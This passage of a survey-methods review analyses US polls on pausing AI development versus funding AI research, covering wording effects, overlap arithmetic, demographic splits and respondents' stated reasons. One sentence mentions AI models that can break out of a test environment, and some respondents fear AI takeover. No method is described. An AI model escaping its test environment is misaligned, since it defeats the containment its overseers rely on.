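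*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a way to reduce both problems. Its researchers did not make people choose a single policy. They asked for separate ratings of several statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement, so that people could express mixed views. To measure support for slowing AI down, they averaged three ratings:

1. support for public campaigns to slow AI development;
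2. support for government regulation that slows it;
3. opposition to government regulation that slows it, with the scale reversed so that a 6 counts as a 2.

A person who tends to agree with everything might answer 6 each time. Without the reversal, the average would be 6, making this person look like a firm supporter of slowing down. With it, the average is (6 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, which is much closer to the neutral score of 4. The correction would be complete if the researchers had used equal numbers of statements in each direction. Their three statements about banning advanced AI are all worded in the same direction, so that measure doesn't correct for the tendency to agree.

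### How many people want both

Eom and colleagues found 61% support for research involving AI, and Verasight found 67% support for a temporary pause. If both figures described the same public, between 28% and 61% of people would hold both views. The minimum is 28% because the two percentages add up to 128%, and the maximum is the smaller of the two percentages.

In the case with the least overlap, the public would look like this:

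| | Favours a pause | Does not favour a pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports research | 28% | 33% | 61% |
| Does not support research | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| Total | 67% | 33% | 100% |

If a pollster made these people choose between research and a pause, the 28% who want both would have to drop one. If they all chose the pause, it would win by 67% to 33%. If they all chose research, it would win by 61% to 39%. The headline could be a large majority for either side, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Small changes in wording could decide which option the 28% chose, and with a larger overlap, even more of the result would depend on them.

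The table makes the public look more divided than it is, because its "do not support" groups include people who are neutral or unsure. Only 16% of Verasight's respondents opposed the pause, so no more than 16% of the public could both support research and oppose a pause. In the Wisconsin survey, 19% opposed research, so no more than 19% could both favour a pause and oppose research. On these figures, at most 35% of the public supports one and opposes the other.

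However, the figures come from different samples, surveyed about two months apart. Random sampling error alone could move the minimum overlap by about 4 points either way, and question wording matters more. If support for a pause were only 51%, as Elsey and Moss found in 2023, at least 12% would hold both views. If it were 21%, the share who preferred the AI Policy Institute's ban to guardrails, the minimum overlap would be zero.

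Some of the 61% may also have been thinking of medical research, which does not conflict with a pause on the most powerful systems. To find out how many people want both a pause and research that could make AI safer, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents about both and explain what each would allow.

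## Who favours research or a pause, and the reasons they give

In American surveys, women are more likely than men to support a pause and less likely to support funding for AI research. People with more education or more trust in science are more likely to support this research, although they see about as much risk in AI as other people. Views also differ by party and age, but which group is more cautious often depends on the question asked.

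### Political party

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In April 2023, however, Elsey and Moss found no party difference in support for a pause. From these two results alone, one might conclude that the parties have moved apart.

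But the two surveys measured different things, since a person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a pause. On another question in their survey, Elsey and Moss did find that Democrats were keener than Republicans on a federal agency to regulate AI. They suggest that people may have pictured the pause as one that companies would impose on themselves, without the government. Democrats and Republicans may therefore also have disagreed about the speed of AI in 2023, but Elsey and Moss didn't ask about it.

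Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) compares answers since 2021 to the same question about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited, but by June 2025 the two parties were almost level.

The table shows how much the party gap varies with the question.

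| Survey | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH (ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos), October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| The same | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | Not reported | 54% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
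| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| The same | Supports federal funding for AI research | 54% | 39% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | Counted with the party they lean towards | 50% |

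The partisan gap on speed was 5 points in YouGov's survey and 22 points in AP-NORC's, less than four months later. If each survey included about 500 people from each party, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 8 points between the gaps, but the actual difference was 17. Opinion may have changed. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats. The pollsters also used different samples and answer options, and may have classified independents differently. If AP-NORC or YouGov repeats its own question and finds a much wider gap, that will be better evidence of polarisation.

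In AP-NORC's survey, most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of each wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with countries like China.

Democrats were keener than Republicans to slow AI down, but they were also the group most likely to support federal funding for AI research. Republicans may object more to federal spending than to the research. When Eom and colleagues asked about funding from industry, 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported it, a gap of 4 points compared with 10 for federal funding. Public First's 2024 poll similarly found Republicans especially opposed to government funding of AI research, a universal basic income and government training schemes. But Republicans in that poll were slightly more likely than Democrats to support an outright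 ban on new research.

### Sex, education and trust in science

The difference between men and women is more consistent. In the Wisconsin survey, 54% of men and 40% of women supported federal funding for AI research. Women were more likely to oppose it (36% to 28%) and to give a neutral answer (24% to 19%). Support for industry funding was 60% among men and 45% among women. These funding figures are the best available guide because the tables on support for the research itself contain errors.

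Women were more likely than men to support a pause in Elsey and Moss's 2023 survey, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. In a poll from around the start of 2026, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, women were also more likely than men to think the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Women's greater caution doesn't seem to come from expecting AI to become more powerful, since Elsey and Moss found them less likely than men to think that AI would become more intelligent than people. In the Wisconsin survey, fewer women than men (22% compared with 30%) thought AI would be very or extremely beneficial for society, and more women (51% compared with 45%) thought it would be very or extremely risky. Both gaps are smaller than the 14-point gap on federal funding, so something else probably contributes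 to the funding gap too.

A reader of a Rethink Priorities study suspected that people follow the views of others like themselves, and noted that most of the people warning the public about AI are white men. David Moss replied that women were more supportive of a pause than men, which counts against this explanation.

Support for federal research funding varied even more with education. It was 55% among people with a four-year degree, 46% among those with some college education and 35% among those with no education beyond high school. Support also rose with income, from 41% in households earning less than $35,000 a year to 59% in those earning at least $200,000.

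Lower worry about AI does not seem to explain why graduates support the research. Among both graduates and people with a high school education or less, 48% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Graduates were somewhat more likely to expect large benefits (28% against 21%).

Trust in science may be more important. Eom and colleagues divided people into three groups using a measure they call the "cultural authority of science". It combines trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Support for AI research was 50% in the lowest-scoring group, 59% in the middle group and 75% in the highest. (These figures fit the survey's overall result, unlike the faulty tables by sex and party.) In the highest group, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Since 75% and 48% add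 up to 123%, at least 23% of this group held both views.

The measure includes confidence in the benefits of science and technology, so some link with support for AI research is almost inevitable. Still, the results suggest that many people judge AI research partly by how they feel about scientists, whatever they think of AI.

### Why age points in different directions

Younger people are more worried about AI in some surveys, and older people in others.

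| Survey | Question | Younger people | Older people | More critical of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) | Younger |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) | Younger |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing at about the right pace | 28% (under 45) | 18% (45 and over) | Older |
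| Fox News, around the start of 2026 | The use of AI is moving too quickly | Less likely to agree (under 30) | More likely to agree (65 and over) | Older |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful instead of rapid development | More likely to choose careful (under 30) | Less likely to choose careful (65 and over) | Younger |
| Wisconsin survey, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65 and over) | Younger |
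| Wisconsin survey, October 2025 | Supports federal funding for AI research | 37% (18–25) | 47% (65 and over) | Younger |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Supports a pause | Less support than the oldest group | Most support in the oldest group | Older |

The AP-NORC age figures come from Pointer (2026), *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Pointer writes that 70% of people under 30 want to slow AI, but the poll asked whether AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times confirms that younger people were more concerned. With 300 people in each age group, chance could produce a gap of about 8 points, so a 10-point gap is fairly modest evidence that the age groups differ.

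The two Fox News polls were taken a couple of months apart, but their age patterns are opposite. One question was about using AI across society, and the other was about how to develop it. Young adults may be comfortable using AI and still want companies to develop it carefully. Similarly, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* finds that younger Americans generally view AI more favourably, even though other surveys show them more worried about its effect on society. A student may like a chatbot's help with essays and also fear that it will do the job she is studying for.

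Older people seem to have different reasons for caution. In Elsey and Moss's survey, the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, even though older people were more doubtful than younger people that AI would ever overtake human intelligence and less likely to think it might cause human extinction. They may have cared more about fraud or the pace of change, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

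Pollsters also divide young from old at different ages. In the Wisconsin survey, 37% of people aged 18 to 25 supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 48% of those aged 26 to 35. The older group was the most likely of all age groups to expect large benefits from AI. YouGov's "under 45" category combines both groups with people in their early forties, so it could easily hide how worried the youngest adults are.

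Opinion among the young may also be changing. Gallup found that attitudes to AI worsened most sharply among young adults in 2026, and the two newest surveys in the table both found younger people more critical. But YouGov's survey was only a few months older, so timing cannot fully explain the difference in results.

### What people expect AI to do

Elsey and Moss found that people were more likely to support a pause the more they worried about AI, the more they expected it to do harm rather than good, and the more likely they thought it was to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. These links remained after Elsey and Moss adjusted for age, sex, education, income and party.

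However, many people's views on a pause don't follow from whether they expect AI to do more good or harm. In the same survey, 51% supported a pause but only 31% expected AI to do more harm than good, so at least 20% of the public supported a pause without expecting AI to be harmful on balance. And 48% expected more good than harm but only 25% opposed a pause, so at most about half of these optimists opposed it.

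These people's views may be consistent, since someone can think that AI will probably turn out well and still consider a six-month pause worthwhile to avoid a disaster. People can also support a precaution without feeling anxious. In their daily lives, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, so at least 23% supported a pause without worrying much.

The survey can't show whether expecting harm makes people support a pause. A person who already dislikes technology companies might both predict harm and support a pause because of that dislike.

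### The public and AI researchers

In 2023, AI researchers were much more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about as many researchers preferred faster progress as slower, while American voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll that year preferred slowing down by a wide margin. The difference is too large for question wording alone to explain, although the researchers were thinking about humanity's prospects and came from many countries.

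The same survey found that 70% of researchers wanted safety research to be prioritised more, but they had not yet seen models that could carry out long tasks alone or break out of a test environment. Some of them may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. And 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

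Experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but the two groups almost agreed on regulation. Pew found that 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The survey cannot show whether the experts' optimism comes from knowledge or from having careers in AI.

The sex difference also appeared among the experts. 63% of the men but only 36% of the women thought AI was likely to have a positive effect on the country. Lack of technical knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason women in the general public are more cautious. Pew surveyed the experts and the public in 2024, before most of the developments that now dominate the argument about a pause.

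### Reasons in people's own words

Three surveys invited people to explain their answers. One organiser asked 1,484 Americans on the website Prolific whether they supported "a pause on further AI research", and picked out 28 comments as interesting. Public First published 32 selected answers from its 2024 poll, half from people who wanted America to stay at the technological frontier and half from people who preferred responsible development. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 people about a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and sorted the explanations of all 342 who disagreed.

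Only the third set says anything about how common a reason is, and only among people who disagreed. The selections can mislead. In the Prolific survey, more people opposed the pause than supported it, but 16 of the selected comments come from supporters and 11 from opponents. (The result differs from those of most polls on a pause, perhaps because this one would have stopped AI research in general.)

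Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations, and that someone with several objections may keep opposing the statement even if the one they wrote down is answered. One woman in the Prolific survey strongly supported a pause, then asked why anyone would program an AI to kill all humans, since programmers are human too. Her question sounds more like a reason to oppose a pause. She may have misread the survey question, or supported a pause for a reason she didn't mention.

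In the Prolific survey, supporters of the pause most often mentioned job losses, according to the organiser's reading of the comments. "Safety concerns" came second, though many people did not explain what they meant. A significant number said that AI might take over. Others objected to the environmental impact of data centres, including a woman who rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction but supported the pause because of climate change. Safety research would do little to reassure her, and a pause on training would help only if it reduced AI's energy use.

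**Not enough is known.** A man in Public First's poll thought people did not know enough about how AI would affect their lives and should take their time developing it. In the Prolific survey, a woman who supported the pause complained that the public receives too little information about the damage AI might do. Another loved how AI had improved her life but supported the pause weakly because she needed to learn more about its goals. The first concern is about AI's effects on society, while the other two are about what ordinary people know. None of the three mentions the starting point of the experts' argument, that engineers cannot explain how their models work.

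About 9% of the people who disagreed with the statement in Rethink Priorities' study said that humans would keep AI under control, often because they thought a program can do only what its programmers tell it to. People who believe this have little reason to want safety research or a pause.

**Others will not stop.** Of the 16 answers from people who wanted America to stay at the frontier, 14 were about its power or security compared with other countries. The question had mentioned China, which must have encouraged such answers. But some people in the Prolific survey raised the same point without that prompt, and one wrote that a pause would let China take over.

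A significant number of people in the Prolific survey would support a worldwide pause but not an American one. Others know about the competition with China and still prefer to be careful. One Republican told Public First that America could deal with China more easily than with AI running amok. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not understand why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

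**The benefits would be lost.** Benefits came up in about 9% of the explanations that Rethink Priorities sorted. Some people who cited benefits still wanted controls, including one who compared AI's destructive power to that of nuclear weapons but thought AI could improve daily life if used properly. In the Prolific survey, one opponent of the pause said AI was already helping many people, and another hoped it would create an economy in which nobody had to work. Only one of the 16 frontier answers mentioned new products that could save lives.

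**Other problems matter more.** This was the most common reason in Rethink Priorities' study:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |
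| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 36% counts only those who disagreed, so it is about 11% of all participants. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they might still support action against the risks of AI. Among respondents below the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of those above it. But the median age was only 30, so this is not really a comparison between the young and the old.

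The same reason can also lead people to support a pause. A woman in the Prolific survey strongly supported one because she thought medicine, clean water and global warming needed scientists' help more than AI did. If she had taken part in Rethink Priorities' study, she might have disagreed that AI should be a global priority, and a reader who saw only that answer could have thought she opposed a pause.

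**Research is needed to understand AI.** None of the 60 selected comments from Public First and the Prolific survey gives this as a reason to continue. Rethink Priorities did not list it as a theme either, although it created a category for an idea that only two people mentioned. A woman in Public First's poll came fairly close when she wrote that people should see what the technology can do, but she meant this as a reason to be responsible instead of trying to stay ahead. An opponent of the pause in the Prolific survey said that someone somewhere would always want to study AI, but his point was that a global pause would be hard to enforce. He suggested better controls on AI development.

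The argument evidently does not come to mind easily, but people did not have equal opportunities to make it in the three surveys. Rethink Priorities asked about priorities and Public First about competition, so few people had reason to mention research. The organiser of the Prolific survey asked directly about stopping research, but half of the participants finished within 82 seconds, and the 28 selected comments leave out hundreds of others. People who never think of the argument might also find it convincing when they hear it. Rethink Priorities recommends interviews and focus groups, in which researchers can ask follow-up questions. An interviewer could ask supporters of a pause what they would want scientists to do during it, and supporters of research whether they would still want it if companies stopped training stronger models.
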